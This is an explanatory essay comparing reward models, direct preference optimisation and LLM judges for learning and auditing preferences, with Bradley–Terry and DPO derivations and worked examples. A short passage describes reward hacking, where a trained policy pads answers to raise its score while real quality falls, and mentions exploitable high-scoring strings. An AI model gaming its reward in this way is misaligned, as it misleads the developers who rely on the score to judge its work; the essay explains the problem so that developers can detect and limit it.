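# Reward models, DPO and LLM judges as ways to learn and audit preferences

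## How reward models, DPO and LLM judges work

Preference learning is a late stage in training a large language model (LLM), in which developers adjust the model using judgements about which of two answers is better. By then the model can already predict the next piece of text in a wide range of documents, and it has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers that people wrote. Imitation is limited because there is no single correct example of tact or caution to copy, and good examples are expensive to write. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

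Developers have three main ways to turn such comparisons into something a model can learn from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model, called a reward model, to give any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the usual pattern for RLHF in 2022. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Developers can also ask another language model, in plain words, to judge the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied this practice systematically. Researchers disagree about whether the separate reward model is worth keeping, partly because outsiders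 could inspect it.

### Preference pairs

Reward models, DPO and LLM judges can all start from a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Liu and colleagues take a real example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person comparing the answers preferred GPT-4's, so it is the chosen response and Flan-T5-XXL's is the rejected one.

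The pair doesn't show why the person chose one answer over the other. Perhaps they wanted the right name, liked the caveat, or just found the longer answer more polite. A system that learns from many such pairs could pick up any of these preferences, which causes much of the later trouble with auditing. Both answers may also be wrong, since the chosen one is only better than the alternative shown, as Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF.

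The labels can come from people. In Anthropic's early work, labellers marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. The researchers reduced each mark to chosen or rejected before training, which discarded the strength of the preference. Meta added this strength to the training formula for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk, according to Lambert in *Reward Modeling*. Human labels are also expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000.

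Sometimes a program can label which of two responses is better, such as when one solution to a mathematics problem is correct and the other isn't. Similarly, if the prompt is for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a few lines of code can check which poem meets that requirement.

Increasingly, the labeller is another language model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave Google's PaLM 2 a text with two candidate responses and asked which was better. They recorded the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2" (a token is a word or a piece of one), which gives a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4. Because the order of the candidates can sway the result, especially with small models, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They estimated that this cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

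### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from pairs, a training procedure needs a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden score, and the chance that someone prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

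The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

If the scores give the chosen response a 0.73 chance of winning, the loss is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, that chance would be 0.27 and the loss would be 1.31. Each training step adjusts the scores to lower the average loss, with the strongest adjustments for pairs in which the rejected response scores higher.

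The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1, and a score on its own has no absolute meaning. Adding ten points to every answer to one prompt, and nothing to the answers to another, also leaves the loss unchanged. Readers can therefore use the scores to rank answers to the same prompt, but the pairs give no direct basis for comparing a 2.0 on a cookery question with a 1.0 on a legal one.

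### Explicit reward models

An explicit reward model is a language model with a different final layer. In an ordinary language model, the final layer turns the network's internal state into a prediction of the next token. Developers replace that layer with a much smaller one that has a single output.

As the network reads a prompt and response, it computes a list of numbers at each token, called the hidden state. The list is 4,096 numbers long in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and 12,288 in GPT-3. The new layer takes the hidden state at the last token, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the reward. If the rest of the network stayed frozen, fitting these weights would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' hidden states, as Liu and colleagues observe. In practice, developers train the whole network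 along with the new layer, usually in one pass through the data, since more passes tend to overfit.

Suppose a reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer in the South African pair at 2.0 and the Zuma answer at 1.0. Under Bradley–Terry, that difference of 1.0 gives an estimated probability of 0.73 that a person would pick the Ramaphosa answer.

Training produces a separate reward model that anyone with the file can run on any text, including text no chatbot wrote. It outputs a number without an explanation.

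### DPO and the implicit reward

DPO has no such object. It involves two copies of the same language model: the policy, which is the copy in training, and the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training began. Both can report how likely they are to produce a given response, by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens. Rafailov and colleagues define a score from the ratio between them:

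implicit reward = β × log(policy probability / reference probability)

A response has a high implicit reward if preference training has made it much more likely than it was before. The constant β, often around 0.1, controls how far the policy can move from the reference model to fit the preferences, with a larger β keeping it closer. Rafailov and colleagues derive the ratio from the same objective that RLHF optimizes. They replace the reward model's score in the Bradley–Terry loss with this implicit reward and train the policy directly on that loss. The core of the method takes four lines of code in Lambert's *Lecture 6*.

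If the log of the ratio for the South African pair is +4 for the Ramaphosa answer and −6 for the Zuma answer, the policy is now about 55 times likelier than the reference model to give the first and about 400 times less likely to give the second. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.6. Their difference is 1.0, which again gives a preference probability of 0.73, so the policy has learned the same preference as the reward model for this pair.

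The two are still not interchangeable. Log-ratios of −1 and −11 would also give 0.73, because the loss depends only on the gap between them, but the policy would then be less likely to give the chosen answer than it was before training. Lambert points to a training run on a small open model, Olmo 1B, in which the gap widened while the probability of the chosen answers could drift down. Computing an implicit reward also requires token probabilities from both the policy and the reference model, whereas an ordinary user of the finished chatbot sees only its answers.

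### LLM judges

In its basic form, an LLM judge needs no training on preference pairs, only a prompt written by the developer. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response and scores it. For example, a template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for step-by-step analysis and then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie.

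Zheng and colleagues describe drawbacks of both pairwise and pointwise judging. Pairwise judging takes much more work as systems are added, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Pointwise scores can miss small differences between answers, and they are likely to change more when the developer changes the judge. Judges also tend to favour the first answer (or, less often, the second), so Zheng and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

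A reference answer can also help a judge. In a very small test of ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

Now for the South African pair again. Shown only the Ramaphosa answer, a judge puts probability 0.6 on a mark of 7 and 0.4 on a mark of 8. The developer could take the likeliest mark, which is 7, or the average weighted by probability:

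0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4

The choice can change the result. If the judge puts 0.9 on 7 and 0.1 on 8 for a slightly weaker answer, that answer's average is 7.1, so the first answer wins. If each answer gets its most likely mark instead, the two tie at 7. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a short proof that the most likely mark can lose such distinctions while the average keeps them. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found the average more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges and two sets of preference pairs. They also found that when a judge writes out its reasoning first, its probabilities concentrate on fewer marks, which reduces the average's advantage.

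The 7.4 is a different kind of number from the 2.0 and the 0.4 above, because a one-point lead on a judge's scale does not imply a preference probability of 0.73. To get a probability, the judge has to compare the two answers directly. If it gives the Ramaphosa answer a probability of 0.80 when that answer comes first and 0.66 when it comes second, the average is 0.73, which is comparable with the other two.

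Developers who want more control over the standard give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. For this prompt, the rubric might require the answer to name the current president and warn that the information may be out of date. A rubric can be general or written for a single question. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes Rubrics as Rewards, a system that generates criteria from the question and a reference answer, then uses them to supply the reward in training. Overlapping criteria are a problem because three versions of "be clear" will count clarity three times. The method in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes redundant ones and adjusts the weights of those that are still correlated.

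Finally, developers can train an LLM judge on preference data. The result, a generative reward model, still gives its verdict in words. *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark for rubrics, compares explicit reward models such as ArmoRM, generative ones such as RM-R1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-GenRM, and general-purpose models such as Gemini 3 Flash used as judges. These categories can overlap, and *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a hybrid with two output layers, one for a number and one for a written critique.

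### What developers do with a score

Scores from a reward model or LLM judge are mainly used for reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model or judge scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. The cycle then repeats with new answers. Basic DPO has no such cycle because it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs collected beforehand.

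Best-of-N is simpler and leaves the policy as it was: sample N answers to a prompt, score them all and keep the top one.

Both uses optimise for the score, which can lead to reward hacking. The policy gets a higher score without getting better by the standard the score stands for, for instance by padding its answers because the reward model favours length. Typically, the training score keeps rising while performance on the real task eventually falls, as Lambert describes in *Over Optimization*. The penalty for straying from the reference model is partly meant to limit this.

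### Why the three are not strict rivals

Reward models, DPO and LLM judges are better seen as answers to separate questions than as competing methods. The questions are who labels the pairs, where the preference is stored, and how it acts on the policy. Wu makes much the same distinction between the source of a reward, the form of the reward model and the learning strategy. A developer has to answer all three questions and can combine the answers fairly freely.

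Lee and colleagues tested two of the combinations. In one, a judge labels the pairs, an explicit reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains against the reward model. The other, direct-RLAIF, has no reward model. Instead, the judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the probability-weighted average score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. One motive for this was that a reward model trained on answers from an early version of the policy becomes outdated as the policy changes.

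DPO depends on outside labels just as much. Lambert reports that most modern DPO runs use pairs labelled by a strong model. UltraFeedback, the first prominent open dataset of this kind, helped start the trend in 2023. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA ran DPO together with a related method on data scored by a generative reward model. The open model Olmo 3 drew on a more unusual method, which treats a strong model's answer as chosen and a much weaker model's answer as rejected, so no one needs to compare the two.

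| Recipe | Who labels | Where the preference is stored | How it acts on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | People | Explicit reward model | Reinforcement learning |
| RLAIF | LLM judge | Explicit reward model | Reinforcement learning |
| Direct-RLAIF | LLM judge, during training | The judge and its prompt | Reinforcement learning |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | Strong LLM | The policy itself | DPO loss |
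| Nemotron 3 | Generative reward model | The policy itself | DPO plus a related loss |
| Olmo 3 | No one; the stronger model's answer counts as chosen | The policy itself | DPO loss |

A fair comparison changes one choice at a time. Researchers can train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same preference pairs, then compare how they rank the same unseen answers. They can also replace a reward model with an LLM judge in an otherwise identical training run. But comparing DPO on a judge's labels with RLHF on human labels changes both the training method and the source of the labels, so either could cause a difference in the results.

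### Three questions for each method

The usual measure of these methods' reliability is accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the method scores the chosen response higher. Consistency also matters, because a judge that changes its verdict when the two answers are swapped is partly measuring their order.

An audit checks, independently of the training process, which preferences a system has learned. A reward model gives the auditor a number for any text, DPO gives a ratio between two models' probabilities, and an LLM judge gives a written verdict, though the reasons it states may not be what produced the verdict.

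Learned preferences may not generalise beyond the training data. In a token-level shift, responses keep their meaning but change their wording or language. In a domain shift, the task changes, for example from general chat to computer code. Reinforcement learning also changes the responses that need scoring, because by late in training the policy has been trained extensively to produce responses that score well.

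## The arguments for keeping a separate reward model, and the arguments against

By early 2024, DPO and LLM judges were so popular that a newcomer could tune a language model without ever hearing of reward models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who later wrote the RLHF textbook, thought the field was neglecting reward models and argued for their usefulness in *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects. Much of the essay is about what people could learn by studying a reward model, whether or not it also helps train a better chatbot.

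### Lambert's case

A reward model can score any text, including text that no chatbot would write. To check for a political slant, for example, an auditor can write two passages that differ only in viewpoint and see which one scores higher. Testing a chatbot for the same slant takes more work, because the auditor has to get it onto the subject and then interpret what it writes. Lambert argues that anyone who can query a reward model about a made-up situation should do so. The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent normally collects rewards from a fixed environment, such as a game. In RLHF the reward model takes the place of that environment, yet developers mostly treat it as a by-product.

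A reward model also takes less compute to query than an LLM judge. It needs no instructions and produces its score in one pass, while a judge needs a carefully worded prompt and may write several paragraphs before its verdict. Lambert returned to this point in the mid-2024 newsletter *RLHF roundup*, suggesting that reward models could replace judges in many evaluations and cut the cost by orders of magnitude.

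A reward model also gives graded scores, so a slightly better answer can get a slightly higher score, which gives reinforcement learning more information to learn from. Lambert worried about judges that only name a winner, and made a similar complaint about DPO, which pushes every pair "all the way into good or bad buckets" during training.

Another of Lambert's reasons is that developers ask an LLM judge for its opinion, and often ask it to explain that opinion, which encourages them to treat it as a person with views. A reward model returns a score, such as 1.3, which people are unlikely to mistake for a person's opinion.

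Another argument for keeping a separate reward model is accountability, since outsiders can examine this stage between the preference data and the finished chatbot. Lambert wanted such examinations to show that reward models encode a particular notion of reward, not human "preferences" in general. The usual alternative name, "preference model", suggests a complete and consistent picture of our values, which Lambert had already called untrue in *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*. But the name can also help auditors, because a company that claims to have modelled human preferences gives them an obvious reason to ask how, as Lambert noted in *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*.

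This part of the case depends on access to reward models, and few were available. Lambert could find only about ten working ones on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and none came from the top laboratories.

The essay also makes the more modest proposal that a developer could train a reward model just to find out what is in the preference data. The same preference pairs can train either a reward model or a DPO policy, so this would make sense even for a company that uses DPO for its product and never runs reinforcement learning.

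Lambert conceded that generative reward models would probably match or surpass conventional ones in the long run, because companies were investing so heavily in generative models anyway. Lambert's current textbook chapter, *Reward Modeling*, still places them behind conventional reward models on the relevant benchmarks, though some of the newer results below suggest the opposite.

### "I love to walk the dog"

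To show how little people understood about reward models, Lambert used one from Hugging Face to score a sentence after adding each word or punctuation mark.

| Added to the text | Score of the text so far |
|---|---|
| I | 1.344 |
| love | 1.152 |
| to | 2.174 |
| walk | −0.385 |
| the | 0.176 |
| dog | 2.305 |
| , | 1.619 |
| what | −0.201 |
| do | 1.255 |
| you | 2.377 |
| like | 1.179 |
| ? | 1.298 |

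Lambert could not explain the pattern in the scores. Adding "walk" lowers the score by 2.6 points, and then adding "dog" raises it by 2.1. The highest score goes to a fragment that ends at "what do you", more than a point above the finished sentence. If the fragment and the finished sentence were answers to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula would give a 75% chance that a person prefers the fragment.

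The oddity arises partly because reward models mostly learn from complete responses, so training does little to control the score halfway through a sentence. Lambert mentions that developers often heavily down-weight cut-off responses during reinforcement learning because their rewards vary so wildly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how this model would rank two finished answers. Lambert also assumed that companies such as Anthropic and Google had much better models.

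A reward model will also score text on which its number means nothing, with no sign that the number is meaningless. This weakens the claim that an auditor can learn from scoring any text at all. Lambert took the scores as a reason to study reward models more, since every RLHF update passes through a filter like this one. That seems fair, but it means someone has to investigate the reward model before anyone can use it as an instrument.

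### Costs, rewards and preferences

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) had already given a more basic reason to distrust the single number. RLHF combines three ideas from different fields and, the paper argues, wrongly treats them as interchangeable.

Costs come from control engineering, where an engineer picks a formula, such as one for the energy a machine uses, and can measure its value and often find its minimum. Rewards come from the psychology of animal learning, by way of reinforcement learning, where an agent tries to collect as much as possible of some signal, such as a game score. Both always give the same value to the same action in the same situation, as a function does.

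People's preferences change over time, with the screen layout and even during a long labelling session, and they differ from person to person. In *costs v rewards v preferences*, Lambert says that fitting one score to them is like learning in an environment that has several reward functions and no label to show which one is active.

The usual justification for representing preferences with one number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It shows that a single utility function can represent someone's preferences if they meet a few conditions. For example, the person must be able to compare any two options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. Combining many people's preferences is also a problem, because Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that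 no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic standards of fairness.

If all this is right, a reward model is a noisy stand-in for something that may have no exact numerical form, and developers then optimise hard against it. Lambert and colleagues suggest ways to test the reward model first. Testers could compare the scores of potentially harmful texts with those of neutral ones, or search for strange strings with unexpectedly high scores, which the policy might later exploit. They could also check that rewording a text without changing its meaning doesn't change its score. Outsiders can already attack a closed chatbot through its public interface, but they have no such access to a private reward model, which the company may reuse to train its next chatbot.

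This is an incomplete argument for keeping a separate reward model, though. DPO fits the same kind of pairs with the same Bradley–Terry assumption, and a judge's overall score also reduces many considerations to one number. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick accept that their questions would still apply without a reward model. They expected DPO to make it harder to see how values are encoded, but also thought that having fewer training steps might leave less room for misspecification and exploitation. Their historical argument therefore supports inspecting whatever has learned the preferences, and it favours an explicit reward model only if that is the easiest thing to inspect.

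### The case for DPO

DPO is attractive mainly because it removes most of the components of RLHF, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as complex and often unstable. DPO also needs little tuning. In their own experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues.

In his Stanford lecture *Life after DPO* (2024), Lambert lists DPO's strengths as extreme simplicity, a good fit with existing software for large training runs, and an implicit reward that people can still use as a reward model. He also credits DPO with making alignment research much easier to enter. This matters somewhat for accountability, because outside researchers understand a method better when they can run it themselves.

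The DPO paper, subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", also argues that DPO keeps an implicit reward. Under mild assumptions, this reward can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant affects neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. If so, an auditor can still get a score out of a DPO model. Experiments are needed to test whether the reward DPO learns from limited data is as good as an explicit one.

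### The case for judges

Zheng and colleagues argued in 2023 that LLM judges save human labour and can give reasons for their verdicts. In one of their examples, a user asks how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. GPT-4, used as the judge, wrote that one answer was repetitive and lacked clear examples, and praised the other for covering interest rates, inflation and employment. A reader can check these remarks against the answers, whereas a reward model would have given only a score for each answer.

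The numbers are hard to interpret partly because people like answers for different reasons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, point out that the most popular comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct. A model trained on votes from both has no explicit record of which quality earned each vote. Wang, Zeng and colleagues instead start with written comments on about 40,000 pairs of answers. A language model extracts the principles each comment mentions and whether the answer meets them, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". The reward model learns to predict yes or no for a given answer and principle. Users can pick the principle when they run the model, which they can't do with a Bradley–Terry model.

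Rubrics take this further. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges that check one criterion at a time, with the reward computed as a weighted sum of the results. Suppose the rubric for the South African question gives three points for the current president's name and one for the warning. GPT-4's answer earns 4, the same answer without the warning earns 3, and "Jacob Zuma" earns 0. The reward is still one number, but anyone can see which criteria an answer failed. A developer who thinks the warning should count for more can increase its weight without retraining the judge.

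Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, use preference pairs to write a rubric. For each pair, a language model proposes a criterion that would explain the choice. The system checks whether a judge using that criterion picks the same response, and revises the criterion if it doesn't. It then selects a varied set of criteria, dropping those that largely repeat others. The researchers can also measure how often each criterion leads to a verdict, how often that verdict is right, and how much accuracy the whole rubric loses without that criterion.

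With a rubric learned from only 70 preference pairs, the small open model Qwen3-8B reached 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. A conventional reward model built on Qwen3-8B reached 78.2% after training on 26 million pairs. Xie and colleagues put the reduction in data at about 370,000-fold.

That comparison somewhat overstates the rubric's contribution. By the reported figures, the rubric added 6.5 points, so Qwen3-8B must have scored about 74.4% as a judge without any pairs. Most of the information it needed to judge answers was already in its weights, from earlier training on far more than 70 examples, and the 70 pairs drew out and organised that information. A developer who already has Qwen3-8B still gains a lot from very little data, but the result doesn't show that 70 pairs contain everything there is to learn about people's preferences. *RationalRewards* (2026) makes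 a smaller claim of the same kind for image generation, where a model trained to write critiques needed 10 to 20 times less data than scalar reward models.

### How well the arguments hold up

Explicit reward models usually train on the same binary labels as DPO. Those labels don't record how much better the chosen answer was, but both methods still produce a graded score, which weakens Lambert's point about graded scores. A reward model can also score new answers during reinforcement learning. That may well matter for training, but it gives an auditor no reason to prefer the reward model's score to DPO's.

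An auditor can also score invented text with a DPO model. This takes about twice as much compute as using a reward model of the same size, because two models have to run, but the total is still small. A stronger objection is that an auditor can't calculate the score if a company publishes a DPO model without its reference model, a difficulty Lambert raised in the 2024 essay.

Judges now largely match reward models on graded scores and speed as well. The probability-weighted average gives a graded score, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues get another by subtracting the log-probability of "No" from that of "Yes". Their model doesn't write out any reasoning, which makes it roughly 100 times faster than judges that do. *Z-Reward* (2026) has a slow reasoning judge produce a distribution over scores and trains a faster model to reproduce it directly. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning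 with Reward Models* (2025) also describes hybrids that write a critique and then give a number.

A stronger argument for a separate reward model is that it doesn't need a prompt, whereas an LLM judge's score can change with the wording of its instructions. But the prompt also lets a developer write down the standard the judge should apply, and nobody can read the standard a conventional reward model uses.

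*SHE* (2025) presents a system for judging the relevance of search results in online shopping, and tries both kinds of reward model. It reports that the reasons behind the scalar model's scores could not be identified, which limited attempts to diagnose and improve that model.

A judge's explanation can help a reader decide whether a verdict is justified, but it doesn't establish what caused the verdict. If a judge writes that an answer omits the date, a reader can look at the answer and see whether that is true. But *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security* (2025) describes language models' explanations of their own outputs as after-the-fact rationalisations that don't reliably reflect their inner workings. Lambert's worry about asking models for opinions looks sound on this point. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) calls many current judges black boxes, the same complaint critics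 make about reward models.

In the formula that Xie and colleagues use, a preference depends on both the rubric and the judge, but only the rubric is in plain language. What counts as "clear" or "accurate" still depends on the judge's weights, so after editing a criterion, someone has to test whether the verdicts changed as intended. Rubrics also need repeated editing. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training, on the grounds that fixed rubrics can miss errors or become obsolete as the policy changes.

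The hardest argument to settle is over which model an audit examines. A reward model is a training target, and the policy may not have reached it. Training may have stopped early, the penalty for straying from the reference model may have held the policy back, or the policy may have learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model that the auditor missed. Finding no problems in the reward model therefore doesn't show that the chatbot has none. With DPO, the implicit reward comes from the policy's own probabilities, so if DPO was the last stage of training, the auditor is examining the model the public will use.

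Even then, the implicit reward measures how much training changed an answer's probability, not the probability itself. In the earlier example, training made the Ramaphosa answer about 55 times as likely. If the reference model had given that answer one time in a billion, the policy would now give it about one time in 18 million, and users would almost never see it.

With a separate reward model, an auditor can compute the same probability ratio for a policy trained by reinforcement learning and compare it with the reward model's scores. Where they disagree, training has departed from its target. DPO offers no separate target for such a comparison. A reward model is also available before reinforcement learning starts, when faults are easier to fix. I think this is a better argument for keeping one than gradation or speed, but it only works if outsiders have access to the reward model, the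 policy and the reference model.

### Four senses of "auditable"

People on each side call their preferred method auditable, and they often mean different things.

A system can be *queried* if an auditor can submit any text and get a score back. Lambert had this in mind with the invented comparisons. Explicit reward models can be queried, and so can DPO models when both sets of weights are available. The dog-walking sentence shows that being able to query a system guarantees little by itself.

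It can be *read* if its standards or reasons are in plain language. Advocates of judges and rubrics usually use the word in this sense. But one explanation covers only one decision. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) distinguishes such local explanations from a global account of how the judge decides in general, which an auditor needs to predict its next verdict.

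An auditor can *trace* a verdict if they can show what produced it, whether that was a feature of the response, such as its length, or particular training examples. This takes an intervention or other causal evidence. For example, a judge might write that it chose an answer for its accuracy, yet reverse its verdict when the answer is made shorter but no less accurate. Its stated reason would then be readable but wrong about the cause.

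Finally, an audit can *predict* what the trained policy does. This sense matters most to users, and none of the other three guarantees it. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes RLHF as a chain in which developers train a reward model on preferences, train the policy on the reward and then evaluate the policy by other measures. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next, so Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Outsiders generally can't check the whole chain at the large companies, from the labellers' instructions, through the data, to the chatbot's behaviour.

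## What the mathematics shows about reward models and DPO

The claim that a DPO model contains a reward model rests on a few lines of algebra. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective, find the policy that maximizes it, and then solve for the reward in terms of that policy. An auditor who uses a DPO model to compute reward scores relies on every step of this derivation.

### From a reward to a policy and back

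In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the policy should earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. For a single prompt, the objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives.

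The policy that maximises this objective has a simple formula. For any answer y,

best policy's probability of y = reference probability of y × e^(reward of y / β) / Z

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why no policy can do better, substitute the formula back into the objective, which becomes

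β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ best policy)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the second term is zero, which happens only when the policy is the one in the formula.

Nobody can use the formula directly to build a chatbot, because Z is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. RLHF gets towards the best policy by trial and error instead. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward:

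reward of y = β log(best policy's probability of y / reference probability of y) + β log Z

Z is still there, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so β log Z cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(policy(A) / reference(A)) − β log(policy(B) / reference(B)))

Two language models can compute everything on the right. DPO adjusts the policy until this formula predicts the labels as well as it can.

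### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and β is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × e^reward | Tuned probability | Log of tuned / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
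| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

The products add up to Z = 1.733, and dividing each by Z gives the tuned probabilities. Answer B loses nearly half its probability although its reward is zero, because the tuned policy depends only on how the rewards compare.

The tuned policy balances reward against divergence from the reference model. The unchanged reference model scores 0.30 on the objective, with an average reward of 0.30 and no divergence. A policy that always gave answer A would score 0.31, with a reward of 1 minus a divergence penalty of 0.69. The tuned policy scores 0.55, with an average reward of 0.74 minus a penalty of 0.19.

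The last column shows the calculation in reverse. Each log-ratio equals the original reward minus log Z, which is 0.55, so the differences in reward between answers are preserved exactly.

If Bradley–Terry holds for these rewards, labellers pick A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%. Only the tuned policy in the table has log-ratios that match all three figures, so with enough labels, DPO would find it without anyone computing a reward.

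### What this means for an audit

The missing 0.55 matters when an auditor looks at more than one prompt. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change how well the scores fit the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only in this way. Equivalent rewards also lead to the same best policy, so an auditor can't tell which one is the true reward even from the finished chatbot.

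By convention, DPO picks the equivalent reward for which Z equals 1, and this can make identical rewards look different. Take a second prompt whose answers also have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but where the reference model already gives the best answer 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. The best answer's implicit reward is 0.08, compared with 0.45 on the first prompt. An auditor might conclude that the model values the best answer to the second prompt less, but its implicit reward is lower only because the reference model already gave it so often, which left less room to raise its probability.

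Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier developers of explicit reward models used a different convention, shifting the scores to average zero. The scores may still be roughly comparable across prompts, since the network can apply what it learned from one prompt to another, but the training pairs don't test this. A rule such as "flag any answer that scores below zero" therefore has no basis in the training data for either kind of reward.

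Reward differences between answers to the same prompt are safer to use. Lambert's test for a political slant, for example, still works if the auditor averages these differences over many prompts. For a DPO model, the auditor also needs to know β, because the log-ratios give only the reward divided by β. Doubling both β and the rewards would produce exactly the same policy.

### When the two methods agree

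The claim that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy is separate from the claim that this policy is the right one given people's preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the first claim under few assumptions. The two methods have the same solutions if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, there is no reference model, and every stage of training reaches its optimum. This holds for any number of preference pairs, whichever answers they cover. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy be able to represent the ideal solution.

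The second claim requires more assumptions, including that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, reward models and DPO both fit the same wrong formula, so agreement between them isn't evidence that either is right.

The pairs also have to cover the answers the policy might give. Suppose labellers in the worked example compared only A and B. The DPO loss would then depend only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for A and B. A policy that gave A 8% of the time, B 2% and the bad answer C 90% would have the same loss as the tuned one. A reward model would also be trained on no comparisons involving C, but it would still give C a score, and that score would have to be about 4.3 points for RLHF to produce the same policy. A developer could notice such a score before training the policy. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof by Song and colleagues that methods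 like DPO, which train on a fixed set of pairs, need better coverage than methods that sample new answers, because without it they can't keep the policy close to the reference model.

Training must also reach the optimum. If it stopped when the gaps in the example had grown to only half their final size, an auditor would rank the answers correctly but underestimate the strength of every preference by half. Training can also widen the gaps too far. Most datasets have just one label for each pair, and the loss for a single label keeps falling as the gap widens, without reaching a minimum. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fisch and colleagues showing that DPO's implicit rewards can grow towards infinity in this way, often leaving even the preferred answers with almost no probability. An explicit reward model's rewards can also grow without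 limit when trained on single labels, but its developer can stop training early and still apply the divergence penalty afterwards.

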